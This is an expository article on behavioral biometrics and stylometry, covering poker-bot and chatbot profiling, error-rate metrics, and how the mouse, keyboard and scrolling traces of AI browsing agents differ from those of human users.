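# Behavioral biometrics and stylometry for telling humans, bots and chatbots apart

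## What is measured and how success is scored

Behavioral biometrics means recognizing a person or program by its behavior, such as how it types, moves a pointer, plays a game or writes, rather than by a physical trait such as a fingerprint or a secret such as a password. Stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, is the branch that deals with text, and scholars have mostly used it to find out who wrote a disputed document. Both fields developed around people, but programs also type, click and write, with measurable patterns of their own, so the same methods can help to separate humans from machines and one machine from another.

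A visitor to a discussion forum opens a thread, scrolls through it and posts a reply several paragraphs long. The visitor may be a person, a bot (a program that follows a fixed script) or an AI browsing agent, in which a language model decides what to click and type in a real browser. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where 56 students and seven AI browsing agents read a thread and wrote a long reply, booked a flight and did some shopping. A script in the pages logged typing, scrolling and pointer movement. Whoever runs such a forum can examine both the list of timed events and the text of the reply.

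### Four questions

That material could help to answer four different questions:

- Is the visitor a human or a machine?
- If it is a machine, what kind is it: a scripted bot or an AI agent?
- Which particular agent is it?
- If the visitor claims to be a certain agent or person, is the claim true?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open, though people often call them all bot detection. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, a set of scripted bots and three AI agents, and tested four classifiers on 600 of the visits. All four recognized all 24 human visits. Two of them also never labeled a machine as human, but they mislabeled 46 and 47 of the 360 bot visits, about one in eight, as AI agents.

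*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch. A detector that has only the labels "human" and "bot" has no correct label for an AI agent, and one of the paper's neural networks classified 39.1% of real agent sessions as human. Adding a third label for agents removed the confusion in the paper's tests. However, the humans in that data were solving CAPTCHA puzzles while the agents filled in forms and read pages, which probably made the classes easier to separate.

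Telling particular agents apart is harder still, because many run on the same software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares six agents and reports that mouse and keyboard data can distinguish agents whose network traffic looks alike.

Checking a claimed identity against one stored profile is verification, a one-to-one comparison. Finding which of many known profiles fits is identification, a one-to-many search. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) makes a similar distinction in stylometry between authorship attribution, which picks an author from a small pool, and authorship verification, which tests a single named author. Cryptography can also support a claimed identity. Under the Web Bot Auth scheme, an agent's operator signs its web requests and the website checks the signature against a registered public key. Xu and Li point out that a valid signature authenticates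 the operator's declared identity but does not establish that a language model took part, since an ordinary script can send signed requests too.

### From a record to a verdict

Nearly all the methods go through the same steps. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, describes them for biometric systems in general, and they carry over to a website visitor with little change:

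1. Record the events or the text.
2. Extract features, which means turning the record into a fixed list of numbers. For typing, two common ones are how long a key stays down and how much time passes between one key and the next. Wang and colleagues computed 50 behavioral features per session, and entered −1 wherever a session held nothing to measure.
3. Build a profile from sessions or texts of known origin. The profile may be a simple average of the features, or it may be a classifier that has learned from labeled examples.
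4. Compare new material with the profile. The result is a distance (how far the new numbers lie from the stored ones) or a class score (how probable each label is).
5. Apply a threshold, the cut-off that turns the distance or score into a yes or a no.

In Xu and Li's system, a function Φ turns the record of a visit, *h*, into a list of 40 features, x = Φ(h). A trained classifier then estimates p_A(x), the probability that the visitor is an AI agent, and the system multiplies it by 100 to get a score. The site sets a minimum score for each protected operation, so it could require a higher score for placing an order than for searching. A visitor who scores below the minimum may get a further test instead of a refusal.

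In one of their analyses, Suddaby and Ross measure the distance between two books by counting how often common words occur in each, putting the counts on the same scale, and adding up the squared differences: D(a, b) = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)², where aᵢ and bᵢ are the scaled counts of word *i* in the two books. *Frankenstein* came out closest to *Valperga*, the next novel Mary Shelley published. Picking the nearest candidate needs no threshold, but it always produces a match, even if the true author is missing from the pool. Allowing "none of these" as an answer requires a threshold.

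ENISA's *Behavioural Biometrics* (2010), a briefing from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, notes that confidence in a typing profile depends strongly on the length of the sample and the time spent training the system. It also lists persistence, the time before a trait changes, among the factors that determine whether a technique works in practice. When a trait changes, which is called drift, the stored profile becomes out of date.

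### Words, characters and browser settings

Stylometry often measures the rates of function words, such as "the", "of" and "not". These words carry grammar more than subject matter, so their rates reflect an author's style more than the topic. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 27 function words, each of which occurred at least twice per 1,000 words in its collection of texts. It stopped at 27 because topical words soon began to appear on the frequency list, with "life" in thirtieth place.

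A character n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive characters, including spaces. For example, "the quick" begins with the 3-grams "the", "he " and "e q". Because n-grams can cross word boundaries, far more n-grams than words are common, so Suddaby and Ross could use 1,500 3-grams, compared with 300 words.

The survey *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019) defines a browser fingerprint as information about a user's device, from the hardware and operating system to the browser and its configuration. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025), a guidance note from the web's main standards body, distinguishes passive from active fingerprinting. Passive fingerprinting reads what every request already contains, such as the network address and the line that names the browser and its version. Active fingerprinting runs code on the visitor's machine to collect details such as the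 window size or the installed fonts.

A fingerprint describes the visitor's equipment, and behavior is what the visitor does with it, so two agents on one laptop can share a fingerprint but type differently. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use all produced the same browser fingerprint on a Mac. Many detectors use both kinds of evidence. Twelve of the 40 features in Xu and Li's detector describe the browser, so its accuracy does not come from behavior alone. However, activity and timing features brought the largest gains when Xu and Li added the feature groups one after another.

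### Five families of traits

In 2008 Roman Yampolskiy and Venu Govindaraju published a survey that sorted human behavioral biometrics into five categories. The last column of this table describes how each category fits a program that runs in a browser or a game.

| Category | What it measures | Example | Can it apply to software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Style of a text or picture | Vocabulary and punctuation in an email | Yes |
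| Direct computer interaction | Use of input devices and programs | Typing rhythm | Yes, but code sets the rhythm |
| Indirect computer interaction | Traces of use inside the machine | System calls and audit logs | Yes |
| Motor skill | Control of the muscles | Gait | No |
| Purely behavioral | Strategy, knowledge and habits | Credit card spending | Yes |

Motor skill does not apply to software, which has no muscles. Direct interaction still applies but has a different source, since a person's typing rhythm comes from hands and practice, whereas an agent's comes largely from the tool that passes its commands to the browser. Choudhary and colleagues concluded that their detector picked up traces of one such tool, Playwright, and no sign of the language model's reasoning. Authorship and purely behavioral traits seem to carry over most directly, since a program's vocabulary and strategy can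 be measured in much the same way as a person's. Yampolskiy and colleagues later named the study of such traits in robots, software and virtual agents "artimetrics".

Yampolskiy and Govindaraju thought that most behavioral traits were not distinctive enough to identify people reliably, though they could serve for verification. Identification is harder because it compares a sample with many profiles, and each wrong profile adds a chance of a false match. If that chance is 1% per comparison, checking a single false claim of identity has a 1% chance of error. Searching 100 wrong profiles has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. With a thousand profiles, a false match is close to certain.

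### Error rates

A verification system's false acceptance rate is the share of false claims it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of true claims it rejects. Both depend on the decision threshold. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, and researchers often quote it because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number.

An invented example shows the trade-off between accepting impostors and rejecting genuine sessions. A website has one agent's typing profile and measures how far twenty new sessions are from it. Ten sessions are genuine, with distances of 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26, 31 and 37. The other ten come from impostors, with distances of 24, 29, 33, 35, 36, 43, 47, 52, 58 and 65. The website accepts any session whose distance is at or below the threshold.

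| Threshold (invented data) | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 30% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 38 | 0% | 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 20, the website keeps out every impostor but rejects four genuine sessions, while a threshold of 38 admits all the genuine sessions and five impostors. The equal error rate is 20%, at a threshold of 30. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the distances for genuine sessions and impostors overlap. Only better features or longer samples could separate them.

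The last three columns hold the measures that machine-learning researchers prefer. Here a positive verdict means "this is the agent it claims to be". Precision is the share of the system's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of genuine agents that receive a positive verdict. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. F1 can hide differences that matter for security. Thresholds 30 and 38 have the same F1, but one admits two impostors and the other admits five.

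When a system tries to tell humans from machines, a positive result usually means "machine". The false-positive rate is then the share of humans the system wrongly labels as machines.

Recall alone can mislead. Choudhary and colleagues searched for the smallest set of features that would catch every AI agent, and found that one was enough, a measure of how straight the pointer's path is. But the resulting classifier labeled every session as an agent, which is why its recall for agents was 100%. Its precision was 0.33 because a third of the test sessions came from agents, and it would be lower if agents were rarer. The F1 was 0.5 for agents and zero for humans and bots, so the plain average over the three classes (macro-F1) was 0.17.

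Used with care, F1 allows a fair comparison between kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues trained two classifiers with humans and all seven agents as classes. The one trained on browser fingerprints reached an F1 of 0.82, and the one trained on behavior reached 0.999. Even the 0.82 may overstate how well browser fingerprints work. Because the students used their own computers, none happened to share a fingerprint with an agent, which could easily occur on the open web.

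That experiment was also a closed-world test, meaning that every session came from a class the classifier had trained on. The classifier would have to give an unfamiliar eighth agent one of its eight existing labels, and the F1 of 0.999 does not measure how often that label would be "human".

A small test can't rule out a high error rate, even if it records no errors. If a system rejects all ten impostors in a test, its actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Xu and Li found no errors in 24 human visits, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 12%. The real uncertainty is larger because only four people made those visits.

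Security rules require much lower error rates. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in, count typing speed and mouse movements as biometrics. They require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000, where false match is the single-comparison counterpart of false acceptance. Demonstrating this would take about 30,000 independent impostor attempts with no successes. The guidelines also recommend wrongly rejecting users less than 5% of the time. This limit is much looser because a rejected user can try again or log in another way.

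Even the strict figure refers only to impostors who don't try to imitate anyone. NIST gives this as one reason for allowing biometrics only in combination with a physical device, and ISO/IEC's testing standard excludes deliberate attempts to fool a system. ENISA also judged many behavioral traits too error-prone to use by themselves, based on ordinary error rates alone. It cited an equal error rate of 22.3% for recognition by touch.

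## Profiles of game bots and early chatbots

ENISA also lists game strategy among the traits that can expose an impostor, and these methods passed from people to programs largely through one game, online poker. Roman Yampolskiy played it a lot as a doctoral student at the University at Buffalo and noticed that many opponents behaved oddly. The journalist Peter Nowak recounts in *When good chatbots go bad* (2012) that they were online at all hours, clicked exactly the same spot every time or ignored requests to chat. After some simple monitoring, Yampolskiy concluded that at least half the players in a typical game were bots. Some worked in teams and shared information about their private cards.

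### A poker player as a list of numbers

Yampolskiy and Govindaraju began with human players, and one aim was to catch people playing on stolen accounts. They used Texas Hold'em, in which each player gets two private cards and up to five shared cards appear on the table. Players bet before any shared cards appear (pre-flop), after the first three (flop), after the fourth (turn) and after the fifth (river). They can fold (give up the hand), check (pass without betting), call (match a bet) or raise it. Software counts how often a player takes each action at each stage. Yampolskiy's *Human Computer Interaction Based Intrusion Detection* (2007) includes this profile of a player named Bob:

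| Stage | Hands | Fold | Check | Call | Raise | Check-raise | Re-raise | All-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 224 | 67% | 7% | 21% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Flop | 68 | 28% | 54% | 32% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Turn | 46 | 24% | 52% | 28% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| River | 33 | 18% | 52% | 33% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 39% |

The table holds 28 percentages, although the paper describes the profile as having 24 values. The number of hands only indicates how reliable the profile is and is not part of it. The river row is the least reliable, since Bob got that far only 33 times. A poker expert can read Bob's strategy from the table. Bob folds two-thirds of his hands before the flop and rarely raises. An opponent who obtained the profile could use it to look for weaknesses.

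Once a profile exists, the system keeps comparing it with the player's current play. If the distance between the two exceeds a threshold, the system alerts the site's administrator; otherwise, it keeps collecting hands. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju, in *Game Playing Tactic as a Behavioral Biometric for Human Identification*, list "no noticeable enrolment period" among the advantages. The player may not notice enrolment, but the site still has to observe many hands before the profile is useful.

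For the 2007 paper, Yampolskiy tested the method on the signatures of 30 players. He compared each signature with one profile from the same player and one from a randomly chosen player, and set the threshold at 75. The system was right in 47 of the 60 comparisons, or 78.33%. It accepted eight impostors and rejected five genuine players. The paper reports error rates of 13.33% and 8.33%, which are shares of all 60 comparisons. Under the usual definitions, which treat impostors and genuine players separately, the false acceptance rate is 27% (8 of 30) and the false rejection rate is 17% (5 of 30).

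With so few players, the actual false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. Even if the reported rates are accurate, they are poor for an alarm system. If one session in a hundred came from a hijacked account, the site would get about 24 false alarms for each hijacking it caught.

Game strategy was also one of the weakest traits in Yampolskiy's survey of published results. Verification accuracies for strategy ranged from 53% to 78.33%, compared with 94.7% to 100% for typing. He thought strategy could identify a player only if the set of players was extremely small. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, a later paper on chess by McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, attempts that harder task of identifying people from their decisions alone. It replaces the table of frequencies with a neural network and uses a training method from speaker verification.

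### Choosing a distance

The 2007 test used Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. For a stored profile *p* and a new session *x*, it is

d(p, x) = √Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here is an invented example with only three actions and a threshold of 0.15:

| Invented data | Fold | Call | Raise | Distance from profile | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | | |
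| Session 1 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Session 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 | Alert |

Euclidean distance gives equal weight to equal differences, however reliable the underlying numbers are. Bob's pre-flop folding rate comes from 224 hands and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. His all-in rate at the river comes from 33 hands and has a standard error of more than 8 points. A ten-point change in either rate adds the same amount to the distance, though a change that size in the all-in rate could easily be due to chance.

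Mahalanobis distance addresses this by measuring each difference against the usual variation:

d(p, x) = √((x − p)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − p))

S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose a player's folding rate has a standard deviation of 0.10 between sessions and the raising rate only 0.03. A shift of 0.06 is unremarkable in folding but amounts to two standard deviations in raising. Estimating S takes a lot of data, because for 28 features it contains 406 separate variances and covariances. When frequencies always add up to one, as in the invented example, S has no inverse until the analyst drops one of them.

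Yampolskiy and Govindaraju replaced both general-purpose distances with measures that draw on expert knowledge of poker. A weighted distance illustrates the idea:

d(p, x) = √Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − pᵢ)²

An expert who thinks raising reveals more than folding or calling might give raising a weight of 4 and the others 1. The invented normal session is then at a distance of 0.07 and the suspicious one at 0.59, which is more than eight times as far, compared with about six times before.

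Using expert knowledge to tailor a measure did not guarantee an improvement. *Dissimilarity functions for behavior-based biometrics* (2007) investigated two tailored measures, and its abstract claims superiority for only one. The abstract of *Similarity Measure Functions for Strategy-Based Biometrics* (2008) also claims that a tailored measure beat the well-known ones, "with respect to the chosen domain". Experts would have to design a new measure for a different game.

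### From players to bots

Yampolskiy describes earlier chess research that tried to predict moves by using game records to estimate how computer players evaluated positions, and only later applied the same techniques to human grandmasters. In *Behavioral biometrics for recognition and verification of game bots*, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2007) instead proposed using techniques they had developed for human players to establish the identity of bots. They expected that as virtual assistants, shopping bots and game programs came closer to people in ability, it would become necessary to verify their identities as we verify people's.

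*Behavioral biometrics for verification and recognition of malicious software agents* (2008) makes the same proposal, motivated by homeland security. According to both abstracts, experiments showed the approach to be feasible for verification "and even for recognition purposes", meaning identification. This is a modest claim, since a method can beat guessing and still make far too many errors for practical use. The results for humans give little reason to assume low error rates.

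Bots may be easier to profile than people in one respect, because a program with fixed rules does not get tired or learn. Its frequencies should therefore settle down as it plays more hands. But every copy of that program plays the same way. Unlike a person's profile, a bot's profile can at best identify a program with particular settings, which hundreds of accounts may be running. A casino could use it to find all the accounts running one poker bot, but not to find out who was behind them.

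Other work on game bots detected them without identifying which bot was playing. Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues separated bots from people by passively monitoring input actions that were difficult for bots of the time. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2008), in *Embedded noninteractive continuous bot detection*, built a test into the game itself. Neither approach needs a stored profile of the particular bot.

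### Artimetrics and the missing authority

The 2008 paper on malicious agents already listed "artimetrics" as a keyword, but Yampolskiy and Gavrilova (2012) made the full case for the field in *Artimetrics*. Their examples of artificial entities were soldier robots, museum guides, office software and the avatars of virtual worlds such as Second Life. They expected that such entities would need to be authenticated, as people already were because of security threats and financial fraud. They also wanted the method to be decentralized to allow "authority-free authentication", which they considered important for open-source and collaborative societies.

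The researchers knew that digital signatures could already authenticate a machine. They argued for using appearance and behavior on the grounds that robots would fit better into human surroundings if they managed identity as humans do.

Behavior can only partly meet the demand for decentralization. Someone has to enroll the agent by recording a first sample and vouching that it came from that agent. Someone also has to store and update the profile. A museum could do this itself for a robot guide that works there every day, and would then have evidence that today's robot acts like yesterday's without asking any authority. But a museum that meets the robot for the first time has nothing to compare it with. It has to get a profile from someone else and trust that it is genuine, which makes the supplier an authority of sorts.

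Sharing profiles also makes forgery easier. Yampolskiy warned in 2007 that imitating someone's behavior takes intimate knowledge, but that with it "fabrication might be very straightforward", so operators should keep profiles encrypted. Knowing a public key, by contrast, does not enable anyone to forge a signature. A decentralized behavioral system would have to give many independent verifiers a file that helps impostors. Such a system seems only to move the need for trust from one central body to everyone who holds a copy.

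In *Virtual Sleuths to Unmask Online Villains*, Yampolskiy told Live Science that the group's software for collecting data and recognizing avatars was experimental and needed to be more accurate. Work on the vocabulary of chatbots had only begun.

### Recognizing chatbots by their words

A chatbot's style is easier to collect than a poker strategy because anyone can talk to the program and save the conversation. In *Evaluation of authorship attribution software on a Chat bot corpus*, Ali, Hindi and Yampolskiy (2011) gathered logs of chatbots talking to one another and to people, then tried to identify the chatbot from the log. They called the area new because nobody had yet profiled artificial authors by their linguistic behavior.

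Ali and colleagues used JGAAP, a program for comparing methods of authorship attribution. According to *JGAAP*, Juola built it because the task had a long history but no clearly defined best solution. A user chooses how to clean up the text, what to count in it (such as words or character n-grams) and which statistical method to use to compare the counts, and can then change one of these choices to see whether attribution improves. In the abstract of their chatbot study, Ali and colleagues claim only that initial experiments demonstrated feasibility.

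For *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2011), Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues measured a large commercial chat network and found 16 types of chat bot. They observed that humans behaved in more complex ways than bots, and built a classifier to tell them apart. Ali and colleagues worked with logs that they already knew involved a chatbot, and tried to identify which one.

The Louisville group's next experiment covered 11 well-known chatbots. According to Nowak, the researchers looked for characteristic words and patterns in several years of transcripts from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which chatbots try to pass as human. Several of the bots had a recognizable style, particularly Alice and Jabberwacky.

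Alice's creator, Richard Wallace, whom Thompson describes in *I Chat, Therefore I Am*, wrote its answers by hand, while Jabberwacky reused things that people had said to it. Alice's recognizable style may therefore be largely Wallace's own, in which case recognizing Alice is much like recognizing any human author. That explanation does not work for Jabberwacky, because its sentences came from many people.

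Contest transcripts are useful because they label the speakers. The University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) give the time of every message and show whether it came from the judge, the chatbot or a hidden human. But the judges choose the topics, and a judge who sets a puzzle about a father and son will draw family words from any bot that responds to it. Short replies are also a problem, because, as *Characterizing Man-made vs. Machine-made Chatbot Dialogs* notes, features easy to extract from long texts are hard to extract from short ones.

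By 2014 Ali had developed a new feature for the task, based on byte-level n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive bytes in the stored file. In plain English text each character takes up one byte, so these are the same as character n-grams. The two differ for characters such as the German "ü", which takes up two bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding. Extracting byte-level n-grams does not require identifying word boundaries or the language of the text.

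Ali combined these runs with a variant of TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from text search. In its basic form, the weight of a run is

weight = f × log(N / n)

where *f* is how often the run occurs in one text, *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number of texts that contain it. With one text from each of 11 chatbots, a run that only one bot uses has its frequency multiplied by log 11, or about 2.4. A run that all 11 use gets a weight of zero. The basic scheme thus rewards catchphrases and discards the function words that much of stylometry depends on, because every bot says "the". It also rewards any topic that came up in only one bot's conversations. Ali reported that the feature identified authors successfully and was independent of language, since it also worked on German. That is thin support, as German and English are closely related and share most of an alphabet.

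### The first reports of drift

Several of the 11 chatbots changed their style over the years, as their creators improved the algorithms or the programs learned from conversations. *Linguistic profiling and behavioral drift in chat bots* examines how such changes affect attribution. Its abstract reports drift in the bots' style and concludes that "any non-zero change" makes identification difficult.

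Taken literally, that conclusion is too strong. Two samples from an unchanged bot will also differ a little, and a threshold allows for such differences, as it did for the first poker session above. Drift causes errors when it carries a bot past the threshold or closer to another bot's profile than to its own. Drift is also hard to measure from annual transcripts, because the judges and their questions change from year to year along with the program. Before attributing a difference between years to drift, one would want to know how much a single version's style varies between judges.

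The University of Louisville's repository marks the drift paper as withdrawn, without giving a reason. It marks Gavrilova and Yampolskiy's *State-of-the-art in robot authentication* the same way, though the magazine that published this 2010 editorial still displays it. The label may apply to the repository's copies rather than the findings, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the drift paper alone.

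Yampolskiy told Nowak that a bot's profile can follow gradual changes over a period of years, but that if someone suddenly replaces all the source code, "obviously we won't be able to do much about it". After a sudden replacement, the old profile describes a program that no longer runs under that name. Companies often update language models this way too. A check against the old profile can show that something has changed, but not whether the cause is an authorized update or an impostor.

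## Telling AI browsing agents from people by mouse, keyboard and scrolling

A website can measure more about an AI browsing agent than about a poker bot or a chatbot, because the agent uses an ordinary browser and its key presses, clicks and scrolls reach the page much as a person's do.

### What a page can record

A browser passes input to a page as a series of named, timed events. Pressing a key produces a keydown event, and releasing it produces a keyup. Moving the pointer produces a stream of mousemove events, and clicking adds a mousedown and a mouseup. Scrolling and pasting have their own events. A text field also produces an input event each time its contents change, which in normal typing means once per character. It produces a change event only when the user has altered the field and then leaves it.

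Suppose someone types "at", pressing the A key at 0 milliseconds (ms), releasing it at 95, pressing T at 210 and releasing it at 300. The hold latency, the time a key stays down, is 95 ms for A and 90 ms for T. The inter-key latency, from releasing one key to pressing the next, is 115 ms. The survey *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) lists six timings for any pair of keys: these three, plus the times from press to press (210 ms), release to release (205 ms) and first press to last release (300 ms).

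People who type quickly often press a key before releasing the previous one. If this typist had pressed T at 80 ms, the inter-key latency would have been −15 ms, and the page would have logged two keydowns followed by two keyups.

For pointer movement, Wang and colleagues borrowed measures that Zheng, Paloski and Wang had developed to verify a computer's user. The measures use three consecutive recorded positions, A, B and C. The angle of curvature is the angle at B, which is 180° on a straight path. The curvature distance is B's distance from the straight line between A and C, divided by the length of that line. With A at (0, 0), B at (50, 10) and C at (100, 0), the angle is about 157° and the curvature distance is 10/100 = 0.1. Doubling every coordinate changes neither number, so people with different screens can be compared. Curvature can't be measured for a movement with only one recorded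 position.

Scrolling is simpler. The main features are how far the page moves in one burst and how long the burst lasts.

### Why human values vary

A person's timings vary because a body produces them. Fingers travel different distances to different keys, and two hands can overlap their movements in ways that one hand can't. A hand moving towards a button usually makes one fast movement and then some smaller corrections, which bend the path. Reacting to something new on the screen takes around a quarter of a second, so Wang and colleagues treated 250 ms without motion as the end of a pointer movement. People also make typing mistakes and go back to correct them. *Cybersecurity* (2022) adds emotion, stress, drowsiness and an unfamiliar keyboard layout to the causes of variation.

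Some of the variation is personal, and researchers studied it for decades before AI agents existed. *The BeiHang Keystroke Dynamics Authentication System* (2013) traces the study of keystroke dynamics to a 1980 RAND Corporation report, which found that professional typists could be told apart by how long they took to type particular pairs of letters. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) rates the method as less accurate than iris and face recognition, and notes that typing patterns change with time. By 2013 Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues were applying behavioral biometrics to bots that posted on blogs.

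Recognizing that a visitor is human is a different problem from recognizing a particular person. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026), a study of devices that pose as keyboards and inject commands, explains that the human class has to include every kind of typist, so an attacker can succeed with any rhythm that passes as human instead of having to match one enrolled person's.

### How an agent's decision becomes a click

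An AI browsing agent works in a loop. Software gives the language model a description of the page, the model outputs a command such as "click this button", and a tool carries out the command in the browser. The model then receives a description of the changed page.

*Whose Agent Are You?* distinguishes vision-based browsing agents, which work from screenshots, from agents that read the page's underlying structure, the document object model (DOM). A vision-based agent may have to scroll to find a button near the bottom of a page, while an agent that reads the DOM may have that button in its input from the start.

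Many of the tools use Playwright, software for controlling a browser automatically that developers mostly use to test websites. Playwright's *Interaction* lists commands such as click, fill, type and hover. Here is how three common steps look to the page:

| Step | Usual events from a person | Playwright's default |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a name | Keydown, input and keyup for every letter | One input event with the whole name |
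| Click a button | Many mousemoves, a mousedown and, after a short hold, a mouseup | One mousemove at the target, then a mousedown and a mouseup with no added delay |
| Reach a button further down | A run of small scrolls | An automatic scroll that brings the button into view |

These defaults suit software testers, who want a form filled in quickly and the same way every time. Playwright's *Actions* recommends the fill command for most text, and typing character by character only where a page handles the keyboard in a special way. According to Playwright's *Mouse*, a pointer movement has one step unless the developer asks for more. The developer can also add a delay between keys, so the traces come from default settings and can be avoided.

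Other agents control the browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface intended for debugging. The protocol includes a command that inserts text without a key press, as an emoji keyboard does.

The browser labels the resulting clicks and key presses as trusted, as it does those from real hardware, a point Choudhary and colleagues make about agents in general. A page therefore can't identify an agent just by checking the label. The researchers also expected agents to alternate between long pauses, while the model works out what to do, and short bursts of commands. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) describes a similar combination in agents that operate phones, whose decisions vary but whose touches are often mechanical.

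### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues measured these traces in OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. They left out Google's Project Mariner because it couldn't complete the tasks at the time. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided equally among the flight, shopping and forum tasks.

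Every agent and participant got a separate copy of the site, at an address containing ten random characters. Stray crawlers could not find these addresses, so the researchers knew which agent or participant had produced each record. The local agents ran on a MacBook, a Windows laptop or a Linux desktop, depending on what each agent supported.

The 56 undergraduates did every task three times on their own computers for extra course credit. The paper reports 546 human records, although 56 people doing nine runs each would produce 504.

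The researchers calculated 418 browser fingerprint features from each visit, in addition to the 50 behavioral features. They used gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They trained separate classifiers on the behavioral features, the fingerprint features and both together, using 80% of the records, and tested them on the other 20%.

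### How the agents entered text

The table gives average latencies in milliseconds, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Visitor | Way of entering text | Inter-key latency | Hold latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Paste event | None | None |
| Comet | Paste event, preceded on Windows by Ctrl+A | None | 2.97 (1.66) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Ctrl+V | None | 66.58 (34.46) |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct filling, or keystrokes when told to type | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.94 (0.24) |
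| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.31 (0.19) | 10.19 (0.90) |
| Skyvern | Direct filling, then keystrokes for the last 20 characters | 9.52 (0.81) | 11.33 (0.56) |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.39 (0.21) | 52.92 (0.53) |
| Students | Mostly keystrokes | 120.43 (78.74) | 97.48 (27.13) |

Skyvern had the longest average inter-key latency of any agent, and the students' was more than twelve times as long. The students' two latencies add up to about 218 ms per character, or roughly 55 words a minute. Skyvern needed about 21 ms per character, and Claude, when it typed at all, entered more than 600 characters a second.

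Hold latency separates humans from agents less cleanly. Manus held each key for more than half as long as the students did. Wang and colleagues write that human latencies varied more than those of any agent, but in their own figures ChatGPT Agent's hold latency varied more, with a standard deviation of 34 ms against the students' 27 ms. This is because the agent used the paste shortcut, in which Ctrl goes down before V and comes up after it, and so is held quite a bit longer.

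Because Skyvern and Browser Use are open source, the researchers could compare their measurements with the code. If a text has more than 20 characters, Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 directly and types the last 20 with a 10 ms delay, which fits the measured 9.52 ms. Browser Use's code sets an inter-key latency of 18 ms and a hold latency of 1 ms, but the page recorded about 5 ms and 10 ms respectively. The researchers think the browser queued the events while it was drawing the page and then processed them in bursts. If so, the measured timing depends partly on the computer, and a faster or busier machine could change it even if the agent stayed the same.

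Instructions can also change an agent's behavioral profile. In the forum task, every agent's prompt included an instruction to type the reply rather than paste it. Only Claude switched from direct filling to keystrokes, while Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted anyway. A site that had recorded only Claude's usual way of filling in forms would have had no examples of its typing.

Counting corrections doesn't help much in telling agents from people. Deletions made up 7% of Manus's keystrokes and 2% of Skyvern's, and the students' rates were comparable. The difference was in when the deletions happened. Manus pressed delete before it began filling in a field. Skyvern typed a complete entry, erased it and typed another with the same meaning, perhaps because the model was trying out several versions. The classifier's features include the number and share of deletions but not their position,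 so it could not use this difference directly.

Some quirks identified a single agent. Browser Use clears each field before writing in it, so it produced twice as many change events in the flight form as other agents. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac yet pasted with Ctrl+V, where a Mac user would press Cmd+V.

### Scrolling and pointing

None of the seven agents scrolled smoothly. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to an element in 0 ms and land on the same positions on repeated visits, as expected if they read the DOM and let the tool scroll. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled down in separate bursts, which fits an agent that examines one screenful at a time. Browser Use did some of both.

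The students' scrolls generally lasted longer and went further than the agents'. But ChatGPT Agent's scrolls, on average, lasted longer and went further than the students', so a site could not treat long scrolls as proof of a human visitor.

The agents and the students differed most sharply in pointer movement. Wang and colleagues found that all seven agents produced pointer events only when they clicked. Each click produced a single mousemove at the target, then a mousedown and a mouseup. The students left continuous trails between clicks. In the classifier that used all the features, the range of the angle of curvature was the second most important, after the presence of a paste event.

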